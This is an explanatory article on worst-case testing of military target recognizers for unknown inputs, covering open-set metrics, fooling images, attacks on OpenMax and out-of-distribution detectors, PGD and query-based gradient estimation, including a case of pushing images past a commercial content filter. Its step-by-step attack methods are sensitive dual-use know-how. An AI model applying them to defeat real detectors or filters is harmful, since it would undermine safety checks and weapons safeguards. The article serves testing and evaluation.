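# Adversarial search for unknown inputs that military target recognizers wrongly accept

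## Recognizers, unknown inputs and two ways to test them

Automatic target recognition uses software to find and identify objects of military interest in sensor images. The images may come from a camera, a thermal imager or a synthetic aperture radar (SAR). SAR builds an image from radar echoes collected as an aircraft or satellite moves, and it works at night and through cloud. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides recognition in SAR images into detection, which locates candidate targets in a large scene, and classification, which assigns each candidate to a category.

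A recognizer is a trained model that assigns a sensor image to one of a fixed list of known classes, each with examples in its training data, or rejects the image. An unknown input is an image whose true class is not on the list, such as an image of a combine harvester given to a recognizer for tanks and missile launchers. Research papers also call such inputs open-set or out-of-distribution (OOD). The recognizer should reject an unknown input, and if it assigns a known label instead, that is a false acceptance.

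Testers can count false acceptances in a fixed sample of unknown images. They can also run a worst-case search, in which an algorithm or a team of people looks for the unknown images that get the highest scores.

### From image to decision

Many classifiers cannot reject an input. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) explains that a conventional "closed-set" classifier always returns the most likely of its known classes, so it mislabels every unknown input. Open-set recognition adds the option to reject an input.

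The usual calculation starts with a neural network that turns the image x into one number per known class, the class scores z₁ to z_K. The softmax function then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The largest of these is the recognizer's confidence. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-Anchored Joint Adaptation*, identify individual radio transmitters by flaws in their hardware, and they use this one number for both jobs: the top class supplies the label, and its probability is the acceptance score S(x). Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SmoothOperator*, write the decision rule in general form, with a threshold that may be called τ:

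- if S(x) ≥ τ, accept x and label it with the likeliest known class
- if S(x) < τ, reject x as unknown

Designers can use a score other than softmax confidence for S(x), and they have good reason to. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) points out that softmax confidence ranks the known classes against one another and does not establish that the image belongs to any of them. With ten classes, an image that scores 6 for one class and 0 for the other nine has a confidence of 0.978. Subtracting 5 from every score leaves 1 for the top class and −5 for the rest, but the confidence is still 0.978. An image that matches one class well can therefore get the same confidence as an image that matches every class badly, but one of them less badly.

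The threshold τ can be set without using any unknown inputs. Yao and colleagues chose what share of known inputs to keep, 80% in their deployment test, and set τ at the score that this share of a validation sample reached. This is realistic, since nobody can list in advance what a fielded system will meet. It also means the designer controls the rejection of known inputs directly but the acceptance of unknown inputs only indirectly.

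### Three kinds of error

A false acceptance occurs when a recognizer assigns an unknown object to a known class, for example by labeling a grain truck as a missile launcher. A recognizer can also be wrong in two other ways, and a test for one kind of error may provide very little information about the others.

A false rejection occurs when the recognizer rejects a known target. For example, a launcher's class is on the list, but S(x) falls below τ, perhaps because of camouflage or an odd viewing angle. An enemy has an interest in causing false rejections because they are likely to result in missed threats.

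In a swap, an object from one known class gets the label of another, as when a friendly tank on the list is labeled as an enemy tank on the list. The acceptance score may not help here. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) describes attacks that alter each pixel of an image by at most 8 of 255 brightness steps to change the image's label. In about 98 of every 100 pairs of one altered and one clean image, the altered image had the higher softmax confidence, so raising the threshold would have rejected the clean images first.

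All three errors can happen without an enemy trying to cause them. Ordinary buses, tractors and ambulances can trigger false acceptances, though a decoy builder may also try to cause them deliberately. The harm from a false acceptance depends on how the label is used. In a search tool it wastes a minute of an analyst's time, but in a targeting system it may make a civilian vehicle a target.

A US Patriot missile battery made a similar error in March 2003, when it shot down a British Tornado and killed its two crew. The Register (2004) reported the British defence minister's list of causes, which included the failure of the aircraft's identification system and the "wide classification criteria" by which Patriot recognized anti-radiation missiles. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the board of inquiry found that programmers had based the criteria on the many such missiles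 available worldwide, and thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Patriot used programmed criteria rather than a trained recognizer, and the board blamed several factors together, but the error was similar in that the criteria for "missile" were broad enough to include an aircraft.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a more recent case, a 2019 strike in Syria. Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis programme, reportedly detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third lost an arm. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. If the account is right, the case illustrates how few steps there can be between a machine detection and a strike, but nothing in the account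 shows that the software misclassified the vehicle.

Since a higher threshold means fewer false acceptances and more false rejections, somebody has to decide how to trade them. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) sets out two standard approaches. One is to keep the share of rejected knowns under a cap. The other is to give each error a cost and choose the rule that minimizes

c₁ × (share of knowns rejected) + c₂ × (share of unknowns accepted)

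Benchmarks tend to weight errors by convention. For instance, *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) calculates "operational" accuracy using a threshold fixed on validation data, which is sensible, but it counts every test image equally, which is hard to defend for a weapon. Commanders and lawyers should decide how many missed launchers are as bad as one ambulance mistaken for a target, because this can't be determined from a test dataset.

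### Counting errors on a holdout sample

Suppose a recognizer has ten classes of military vehicle. This is a realistic number, since MSTAR, the standard public set of radar images, has ten vehicle types, as *Knowledge-Informed Neural Network for Complex-Valued SAR Image Recognition* (2025) notes. The developer sets τ so that the recognizer accepts 95% of known-class images. Testers then show it 1,000 holdout images, which are images of unknowns that the developer kept out of training. These include 50 images each of 20 vehicle types outside the ten classes. If the recognizer accepts 30 of them, its holdout score is 30/1,000, or 3%, ignoring uncertainty from the sample size.

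Researchers mostly report two measures related to this number. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, is the share of unknowns accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of knowns. In the example it is about 3%, because the developer happened to choose that threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly drawn known image has a higher acceptance score than a randomly drawn unknown one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 100% means the score separates knowns from unknowns perfectly, and 50% means it does no better than chance.

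A detector can have a high AUROC and still accept many unknown inputs. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, tested a detector on a classifier of small photographs and got an average AUROC of 93.5% and an average FPR95 of 25.8%, which means that it accepted about a quarter of the unknowns. It accepted 5.7% of the unknowns when they were photographs of house numbers and 48.6% when they were photographs of places. A holdout score can therefore depend heavily on the sample of unknowns as well as on the recognizer.

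The measured rate of false acceptance also depends on how the threshold is chosen. FPR95 and similar metrics usually use a threshold set on the known images in the test itself, which a fielded system cannot do. Yao and colleagues reported results for both kinds of threshold. With a threshold chosen on test data to retain 90% of known transmitters, their system accepted 4.7% of unknown ones. With a threshold fixed beforehand, it accepted 0.75%. Much of the gap presumably arises because the fixed threshold was stricter, since they had set it to retain only 80% of the validation sample, but a buyer shown only one figure would get a very different impression depending on which it was.

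*The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (2025) describes real recognizers that closely resemble the invented one. Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio, two of whom work at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, trained radar recognizers on ten "mission targets" and called everything else a confuser. They used three confuser types in training as examples of what to reject and kept the rest for testing, as a proper holdout. For S(x) they used the magnitude of the vector of values in the network's next-to-last layer, after training the network to make it large for mission targets and small for confusers.

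Their averaged ensemble of 25 models, trained on data that included 250 measured radar images, reached an AUROC of 0.952. It labelled 92% of mission targets correctly when the test contained no confusers. With confusers present and a threshold applied, overall accuracy fell to 74%. Flynn and colleagues traced much of the loss to confusers that the ensemble accepted. These were concentrated in two of the ten classes, which an average would not have shown.

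### Looking for the worst case

US defence programmes test a new system in two stages. AcqNotes' *Development Test and Evaluation* explains that developmental testing checks the system against its technical specifications, while operational testing checks whether typical military users can use it effectively in combat. DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* places developmental testing before Milestone C, the decision on low-rate production, and operational testing before the decision on full-rate production.

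At either stage a tester can ask two different questions about unknowns. The holdout question is about an average. For holdout images x₁ to x_n,

holdout score = (1/n) × Σ 1[S(xᵢ) ≥ τ]

where the bracketed term is 1 if the recognizer accepts the image and 0 if it does not. The worst-case question is about a maximum. For a search set A of unknown inputs,

worst case = max S(x) over all x in A

and the recognizer fails if this maximum reaches τ.

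In the invented example, the 30 accepted images already show that the recognizer sometimes accepts unknowns. A search is worth the money only if it answers a narrower question, such as whether there is any angle from which the recognizer accepts an ambulance, or whether a trivial change to one of the 970 rejected images can get it accepted.

Every such search has four parts, and a result means little until all four are on the table.

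The *search set* has to be defined first, because a worst case over unlimited inputs is uninformative. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, considered defining the worst case over all unknown images at once, but rejected this because a single high-confidence image would drive the result to nearly zero. They instead searched around each outside photograph separately, with a perturbation budget, written ε, that let every pixel value move by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. A search set could also be all poses of one truck in a simulator.

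The *objective* is the quantity that the search tries to raise. It should be the score on which the fielded system really decides, and getting this wrong can make a weak recognizer look strong. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* has a good illustration, again with altered images of known classes. A detector that checked how stable the label stayed under small changes told altered from clean images with an AUROC of 0.80, so long as the attack ignored the detector. Once the attack's objective included stability, the AUROC fell to 0.09. (The attack also changed the label less often, so the attacker paid something for it.)

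The *search procedure* is the method for moving through the set, whether by following the network's gradients uphill, trying random changes, or asking people to think of awkward objects. It matters because the true maximum is usually impossible to compute. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) describes the problem as intractable and uses bounds instead. The highest score a search finds is a lower bound on the maximum. A certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no input in the set scores above a given value, provides an upper bound.

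Meinke and colleagues measured a large gap between average and worst-case performance in one of their recognizers, which sorted photographs into nine kinds of animal. It had been trained to report low confidence on many outside images. On unaltered photographs of cars, its AUROC was 99.9%. After a search within the budget of 0.01 around each photograph, the AUROC fell to 1.8%. For aircraft, it fell from 99.7% to 0.4%. These figures come from everyday photographs and a 2021 network, so they do not carry over to a military sensor, but they show that a very good average does not guarantee a tolerable worst case nearby.

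The remaining part is the *validity check*, which establishes that an input found by search is truly unknown, realistic and reproducible. Meinke and colleagues hardly needed to check that their inputs were truly unknown, because a one percent change in brightness does not turn a car into an animal. A search that generates whole images does need this check, because it may produce an image of a known class. For example, if the ten-class recognizer accepts a generated image as a tank with a score of 0.99, and the image does show a tank of that class, then the recognizer was right and the search has not found an error.

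## Why recognizers can be confident about inputs they were never trained on

Recognizers often assign very high confidence to unfamiliar inputs, mainly because of how classifiers learn, regardless of the sensor. If they assigned low confidence to all such inputs, worst-case search would find little.

### Boundaries without limits

Suppose a recognizer has two known classes, tanks about 7 metres long and missile launchers about 12 metres long, and it uses length alone. A single boundary between them, say at 9.5 metres, is enough to classify every training image correctly. If the gap between the two class scores equals the distance from the boundary in metres, a typical launcher gets a softmax confidence of 0.92. A 30-metre river barge gets a confidence that rounds to 1, because it is much farther from the boundary on the launcher side. Training did not set a maximum length for launchers because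 none of the training images required one.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, suggest that image classifiers have the same problem in many more dimensions. These classifiers are discriminative models, which learn how probable each label is given an image but not how probable the image itself is. They divide the space of possible images among the known classes, so the region belonging to a class can be far larger than the part its training images occupy. An image deep inside that region can get a very confident label even if it resembles none of the training images.

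Softmax makes this worse because its outputs sum to one, so a ten-class recognizer can come no closer to "none of these" than an even split of 0.1 each. Designers who put a threshold on softmax confidence hope that unknown images will produce a roughly even split, but ordinary training uses only known images and does nothing to produce one.

### Far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of networks makes confident predictions far from the training data in almost every direction. These networks are built from ReLU units, which turn an input t into max(0, t).

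A ReLU unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the class scores are a linear function of the image plus a constant. Each combination of states holds within one flat-sided convex region of the input space, and the number of regions is finite.

Now multiply an image x by a growing factor α, which moves it along a straight line away from the origin. The line can't leave a convex region and come back to it later, so with finitely many regions it must eventually enter one that it never leaves. There the class scores are

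f(αx) = α·Vx + a

where V is a fixed matrix and a is a fixed vector. As α grows, so does the gap between the top score and each of the others, and softmax turns a growing gap into a confidence that tends to one. The theorem needs only that no two rows of V are identical, since identical rows would keep the gap between two classes constant. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition.

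If two classes have scores of 2 and 1, the confidence in the top class is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. Ten times farther out, ignoring the constant a, the scores are 20 and 10 and the confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁰), or 0.99995. The scores are larger, but the evidence for the top class is no better. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all the scores by a constant before the softmax, doesn't solve this, because moving the input farther out by the same factor cancels the correction. The problem does depend on the architecture, though. Hein and colleagues also proved that in radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on distance to the training examples, confidence approaches an even split among the classes far from the data.

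Pixel values are bounded, usually between 0 and 1 after conversion, so a real image can move only so far outward and may never reach the region where the theorem holds. Many systems also normalize the brightness of each image, which would cancel a pure change of scale.

Hein and colleagues tested how much protection the bound gives. They scaled up random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence, then clipped the pixel values back into the valid range. Four networks trained on digits or small photographs still gave more than 95% confidence to between 98.7% and 99.9% of the clipped images. For the network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, the median scaling factor was 8.1. At that factor, clipping sets about seven in eight pixel values to full brightness, so these inputs were valid images but mostly white with darker specks.

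They also ran a worst-case search around smoothed noise images, with a perturbation budget of 0.3. At the threshold that accepts 95% of known images, a network for handwritten digits accepted almost none of the noise before the search and all of it afterwards. Adding noise images to the CIFAR-10 network's training data cut its acceptance of fresh noise from 82% to zero, but it still accepted 98% of the noise images after the search.

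### Fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues gave the first large demonstration that a search could find, for many classes, unrecognizable images that a network classifies with high confidence. They mainly attacked AlexNet, which was trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They also attacked LeNet, a smaller network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

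Two of their searches used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs only the network's outputs:

1. Keep an archive with the best image found so far for each class.
2. Pick an image from the archive at random and mutate it.
3. Run the mutated image through the network and record its confidence for every class.
4. Wherever the new image beats the current champion of a class, put it in the champion's place.
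5. Repeat for thousands of generations.

The two searches differed in how they represented an image. The direct encoding stored every pixel value and started from random noise. The indirect encoding stored a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates. Evolution altered this network, and the images it produces tend to have symmetrical and repeating patterns. People had already used such networks to breed recognizable pictures, and Nguyen and colleagues had hoped to do the same.

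On digits, the direct and indirect encodings both reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, with images that look nothing like digits. On ImageNet, the indirect encoding reached a median of 88.1% after 5,000 generations. Real photographs that the network classified correctly had a median of 86.7%, so a threshold that rejected half of them would still have accepted the fooling images for about half the classes. The direct encoding did much worse on ImageNet, reaching a median of only 21.6% after 20,000 generations, although it exceeded 99% confidence for 45 classes.

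A third search used gradients and so needed white-box access. It started from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise, calculated how the target class's probability would change with each pixel, and moved all the pixels in the direction that raised that probability. Repeating this step produced mostly unrecognizable images that the network assigned to the target class with 99.99% confidence.

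The direct encoding's poor result turned out to be due more to the limited search than to the network. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) reran it on AlexNet and got a median confidence of 26% with the original number of queries per class, and 99.9% with about six times as many. The paper also introduced a simpler search that starts from a black image, changes one colour value of one random pixel at a time, and keeps the change if confidence in the target class rises. On ResNet-50, a more modern network, this search reached a median confidence of 98% after altering just over 1% of the pixels. A vision transformer, an even newer design, was the easiest of the three networks to fool.

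Testers and enemies who can't get the fielded model need to know how often images that fool one network also fool another. Nguyen and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. On ImageNet, 64% of the images evolved on one network got the same label from the other, but only 6% got at least 99% confidence from both. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different architectures, about a fifth of the images got the same label from both. Searching on a stand-in model will therefore find some of the fielded model's errors and miss many others. Averaging the confidence of three different networks helped only partly, since evolution still found images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

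One remedy is to add the fooling images to the training data as an extra class. Nguyen and colleagues tried this for fifteen rounds on digits, evolving new images against each retrained network, and the images from the last round still received a median confidence of 99.15%. On ImageNet, a single round cut the median from 88.1% to 11.7%. They suspected that the results differed because patterned images are easier to tell from photographs than from digits. The retrained ImageNet network also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures made with the same encoding into the fooling class, which suggests that it had learned the generator's style rather than what makes an image meaningless.

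The ImageNet success may not be very reliable either. When Gupta and colleagues retrained AlexNet on images from the same kind of search, the median confidence fell only from 91% to 84%. The difference may be because they fine-tuned an existing network, whereas Nguyen and colleagues trained a new one and gave the fooling class about seven times as many images as an ordinary class. Against Gupta and colleagues' own pixel-by-pixel search, retraining mostly raised the number of queries needed.

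### OpenMax and the attacks on it

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) responded to the fooling images with OpenMax, a replacement for softmax that includes an unknown class. OpenMax tries to limit how far an input can be from a known class and still be accepted. For each known class, it averages the class-score vectors of the training images that the network classified correctly. It then fits a statistical distribution to the largest distances between those vectors and their average, to model how far a genuine member of the class can be from that average.

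OpenMax measures how far a new image's score vector is from the average score vectors of the top-ranked classes. It reduces the scores of classes whose average is too far away and adds the amount removed to the unknown class's score. For example, if a known class has a score of 10 and a weight of 0.3, it keeps 3 and the unknown class gets 7. OpenMax rejects the image if the unknown class is the most probable, or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

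Bendale and Boult argued that OpenMax would reject fooling images because the search that produces them raises the score for one class without adjusting the rest. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the scores for other sharks and large fish, which a fooling image generally doesn't do. An image would need a plausible pattern across all 1,000 scores to get past OpenMax, and they hoped that any image with such a pattern would also look to a person like the class it was assigned.

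"Towards Open Set Deep Networks" tested OpenMax on 50,000 images from known classes, 15,000 photographs from unknown classes and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 correctly than softmax with its best threshold, a gain of about 4 percentage points. The paper also proves that OpenMax accepts only a bounded region, but the bound is in the space of class scores, and very different images can have the same scores. It acknowledges that OpenMax would probably not reject unknown classes that are close variants of known ones. I expect those to be the hardest and most common cases for a vehicle recognizer.

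The fooling images in that test came from searches against ordinary networks, so nobody had yet tried to fool OpenMax itself. Two years later, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017) did so in *Adversarial Robustness*. Their search moved an image's whole score vector toward the average that OpenMax stores for the target class, rather than raising only that class's score. They started from two patterned images and two noise images, all of which OpenMax had rejected, and aimed each at all 1,000 classes. They reached 95% to 98% of the targets, compared with 73% to 82% when the search aimed at the class score alone.

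These figures probably overstate the weakness somewhat. Rozsa and colleagues accepted the most probable class without applying the probability threshold, and they stopped each search as soon as the label changed, so some of the winning probabilities may have been low enough for a threshold to reject the input. But the original argument depended on the whole score pattern being hard to match, and a gradient search matched it quite easily. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023), in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, cite later work that also found OpenMax vulnerable, and they raised other acceptance scores by perturbing photographs of novel objects.

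A newer experiment followed the same course. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, started from correctly classified photographs and forced them to change more and more while keeping the network's label. They dissolved into coloured noise, yet the confidence stayed near 1.0. Detectors that used the network's confidence flagged none of them. One that measured distance from the training data in the network's internal features flagged all of them, until Borji added evasion of that detector to the search's objective, after which it failed as well. (A second network still recognized about half of the most heavily altered CIFAR-10 images, so some of them may have kept traces of the original object.)

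### The wrong question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that finding a better score won't fix these failures in a network trained only on known classes. Confidence scores measure whether the network is unsure which known label to assign, and feature distances measure whether the image produces unusual internal values. Neither measures whether the object belongs to a known class. A network that separates cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as a cat or a dog if the airplane has one of the features that distinguish the two animals.

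The experiments used ordinary photographs, with no adversarial search. In one, a network was trained on airplanes, cats and trucks and then shown dogs. Training had not required it to learn the features that separate dogs from cats, so its internal representations of the two overlapped, and a feature-distance detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Across 14 ImageNet models, detectors using confidence-type scores accepted on average more than 60% of unknown images when the threshold was set to accept 95% of known ones.

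Li and colleagues then tested the usual fixes. Adding an "other" class worked when the unknowns in the test resembled those in training. A network trained to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", could reject bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice. Detection improved slowly as models grew larger. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that generative models, which estimate how probable an image is, would lower confidence in labels on improbable images. Li and colleagues found that models that fitted the known data better were often no better at detecting unknowns, and sometimes worse.

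I find the argument convincing as a warning against trusting a score because of its name, but detection isn't hopeless. The Air Force researchers' radar ensemble, for example, usually scored targets above confusers that were not in its training data. Given the result for the "other" class, though, such a success may depend on how closely the test confusers resembled the ones in training.

Higher accuracy on the known classes does not reliably make a recognizer better at detecting unknowns. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 versions of ResNet-50, trained on the same ImageNet data with different methods. It tested 21 detectors on each version, using eight sets of unknowns. Detection generally improved with accuracy up to the standard model's 76.2%, then declined slightly. Some training methods that raise accuracy also squeeze the class scores into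 a narrower range, so the scores of knowns and unknowns overlap more.

The decline was small, with a rank correlation of only −0.08, and one architecture isn't enough to settle the question. I think a buyer should care more that the pairing of model and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than the choice of either one alone. If a developer retrains a recognizer to make it more accurate, the old holdout score may no longer apply, even though the detector's code hasn't changed.

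Krumpl and colleagues also provide some support for the view that a confidence score measures doubt about the label. Softmax confidence separated unknowns from correctly classified known images with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified known images with an AUROC of 67.7%.

### Noise and real sensors

A programme manager might reasonably object that no camera over a battlefield will ever record an evolved pattern or a black frame with a few coloured pixels. The researchers fed these images to the networks directly as files. Lenses blur fine detail, so a pattern that depends on exact pixel values may stop working once it is photographed.

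A thousand fooling images don't tell a buyer how often a fielded recognizer will accept a tractor as a target. But the objection that real sensors rarely produce such images is weaker for SAR, whose images are grainy even when the radar works properly, and jamming or a failing sensor can make any image worse. An enemy may also put patterns into the scene on purpose. In *Vision Transformers* (2025), Cools, Maathuis and colleagues tested adversarial patches meant to hide people from four classifiers, with success rates from 40% to nearly 100%. These results show that patterns can cause missed targets, but not that they can cause false acceptances.

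The objection does not show that the recognizer is safe on realistic inputs. Li and colleagues measured high acceptance rates on ordinary photographs, and training a recognizer to reject noise doesn't fix that problem. Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to give low confidence even on the worst noise that a search could find. Its acceptance of such noise fell from 100% to 0.8%, but its acceptance of photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, only fell from 71.5% to 71.1%. A recognizer could therefore pass a demanding noise test and be no better at rejecting real objects it wasn't trained on. To find the objects it wrongly accepts, testers have to search among images that the sensor could plausibly record.

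## Perturbing images of novel objects until they are accepted

Testers can keep a search among plausible images by starting from a real one. They take a photograph of an object that isn't on the recognizer's list, such as a combine harvester, and check that the recognizer rejects it. Then they look for a small change to the pixels that makes the recognizer accept the image. Such a small change can't turn the harvester into a tank, so acceptance is an error.

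The search set consists of every image within the perturbation budget ε of the original. Papers state ε either on a scale from 0 to 1 or in brightness steps out of 255. A common choice is 8/255, or about 0.03.

### Small changes that add up

Suppose a recognizer has a single known class and looks at images of 10,000 pixels. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products and a constant. The result is a number called the logit, z, which it converts into an acceptance score:

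S(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The weights have an average absolute value of 0.01. A picture of a tractor has a logit of −1, so its score is 27% and the recognizer rejects it.

Now add 0.03 to every pixel with a positive weight and subtract 0.03 from every pixel with a negative one. Each pixel raises the logit by 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003 on average, and 10,000 such increases add up to 3. The logit goes from −1 to 2 and the score from 27% to 88%, although no pixel has changed by more than 3% of the range from black to white. (This assumes that no pixel was already within 0.03 of either end.)

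Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If every weight has a magnitude of 0.01 and each pixel moves up or down by 0.03 at random, most of the effects cancel. The logit typically moves by 0.0003 × √10,000 = 0.03, which changes the score by about half a percentage point. A recognizer can therefore pass thousands of tests with random noise and still wrongly accept an image found by a search with the same limit on pixel changes.

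### Projected gradient descent

A neural network isn't linear, so the best direction for each pixel changes as the image changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) handles this by taking many small steps and recalculating the direction each time. It is the standard search for this problem, and it needs white-box access:

1. Start from the rejected image x₀ and add a random change within the budget.
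2. Run the image through the recognizer and compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the score rises or falls as each pixel gets brighter.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α, making it brighter where the gradient is positive and darker where it is negative.
4. Project the image back into the search set. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, return it to the nearest allowed value, and do the same for any pixel darker than black or brighter than white.
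5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, keeping the highest-scoring image found so far.
6. Stop when the recognizer accepts the image, when the score no longer rises, or after a fixed number of steps. Then restart from a different random change and keep the best result of all the runs.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇S(xₜ))]

For example, take a pixel with an original value of 0.50, a budget of 0.03 and a step of 0.01. If the gradient stays positive, the pixel goes to 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. The next step would take it to 0.54, but the projection returns it to 0.53. (The word "descent" is there because programmers usually write the search as lowering a loss, and raising S(x) is the same as lowering −S(x).)

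Testers who only need to know whether the recognizer can fail may stop the search as soon as S(x) reaches τ. If they want the worst case in the set, they have to continue, since an image that barely passes one threshold might fail a slightly higher one.

### Attacking the label and attacking the rejection score

Researchers developed PGD to make classifiers mislabel images of known classes, and its usual objective is to increase the error on the correct label. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) point out in *Better the Devil you Know* that an unknown image has no correct label. The search therefore needs a different objective.

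Testers can raise S(x) to test whether the recognizer will accept the harvester as anything, or raise the score of one class to test whether it will accept an ambulance as a missile launcher. Sehwag and colleagues targeted one class, which they either picked at random or set to the class the network considered least likely. One of their objectives was to widen the gap between the target class's score and the highest score among the other classes, up to a chosen margin. Searches for a single class are harder, so a failed one doesn't rule out acceptance under another label.

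A search that stops as soon as the label changes may leave an image that the recognizer's rejection threshold still excludes. The label changes when a second class's score catches up with the first's, and two tied classes can each have a softmax confidence of at most 50%.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, found that attacking an image's label had little effect on whether detectors rejected the image. They altered images of known classes by at most 1/255 to change their labels. Their detectors rejected 5% of the unaltered known images and between 4% and 13% of the altered ones. Under the same limit on alteration, they then attacked the score used to decide rejection, lowering it for known images and raising it for unknown ones. At the threshold that accepted 95% of the altered known images, four standard detectors accepted between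 90% and 100% of the altered unknown ones.

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, found that some published defences had looked strong only because earlier tests attacked the classifier instead of the detector, or used very small perturbation budgets. When they attacked the detectors directly with a budget of 8/255, almost all of the defences did worse than random guessing at telling known images from unknown ones.

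Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) explain in *HALO* that the objective also has to fit the score the recognizer uses. If the score is softmax confidence, the search pushes the outputs away from an even split. If it is distance in feature space, the search has to reduce that distance. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) adapts PGD in the same way to systems that flag abnormal images, using it to lower the anomaly scores of abnormal images.

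Scores with several components take more work to attack. *TriScore* (2026) describes a detector whose score has three, one of which contains a gradient, so an exact search would need second derivatives. The attack recalculates that part at every step but treats it as a constant when choosing a direction. It aims both to change the label of a known image and to keep the detector from rejecting it, and it scales the gradients of these two aims to the same length so that neither dominates. Testers of a commercial recognizer should expect to do similar engineering, because a standard attack from a software library won't account for the vendor's rejection rule.

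### Estimating the gradient from queries

With black-box access, testers can't compute the gradient, but they can estimate it if the recognizer returns its scores. The simplest method is finite differences. Brighten pixel i by a small amount h and record the score, then darken it by h and record the score again. The slope for that pixel is approximately

[S(x + h·eᵢ) − S(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

where eᵢ is an image with a 1 at pixel i and zeros elsewhere. For 10,000 pixels, a single step of PGD would take 20,000 queries. Changing random groups of pixels together is much cheaper. With 100 groups a step takes 200 queries, though the estimate is rougher because all the pixels in a group have to move in the same direction.

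Sehwag and colleagues used random groups to attack Clarifai's commercial content filter, which sorts images into "safe" and four objectionable categories, including "explicit" and "gore". They started from 30 images of handwritten digits, clothing and noise, all of which the filter classified as safe. For every image, the search found perturbed versions that the filter put in each of the four objectionable categories, with 3,000 queries on average and a mean confidence of 0.7.

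A tester with the software on a bench can easily run 3,000 queries, but an enemy would rarely get that many tries at a fielded system. The method also requires seeing the recognizer's scores. If the recognizer returns only a label or a rejection, most small changes to the image leave the output the same, so there is no slope to estimate.

### The 2019 experiments

Sehwag and colleagues tested 11 networks trained on three public datasets. Their main experiments used CIFAR-10 and two detectors that were then state of the art. One, ODIN, applies temperature scaling and slightly alters each image to raise the network's confidence before scoring it. The other, a confidence-calibrated classifier, learns from generated images near the class boundaries to assign equal probability to every class when an input is unfamiliar.

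The detectors caught close to 85% of unmodified unknown images, at thresholds that accepted 95% of known ones. The search ran 100 steps of PGD toward a random target class. The table gives the share of perturbed unknowns that each detector missed.

| Starting images | ODIN, 8/255 | ODIN, 16/255 | Calibrated, 8/255 | Calibrated, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 68.8% | 97.4% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
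| VOC12 photographs | 74.4% | 97.4% | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| Internet photographs | 81.6% | 98.7% | 42.5% | 45.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 72.6% | 99.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Random noise | 0% | 4.2% | 20.9% | 21.9% |

The worst figure, 99.8%, comes from perturbed digits at twice the usual budget, but ODIN also missed most of the perturbed photographs at 8/255. This network was the only one on which it resisted searches that started from noise. On another, it missed nearly all the inputs those searches produced.

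The calibrated classifier's much better result is suspect because its miss rate did not approach 100% even when the search had an unlimited perturbation budget. With no limit, the search could have turned any image into an ordinary photograph of a known class, which the detector would usually accept. Acceptable images therefore existed, but PGD failed to find them. Sehwag and colleagues suspected that the network's gradients gave the search little useful information.

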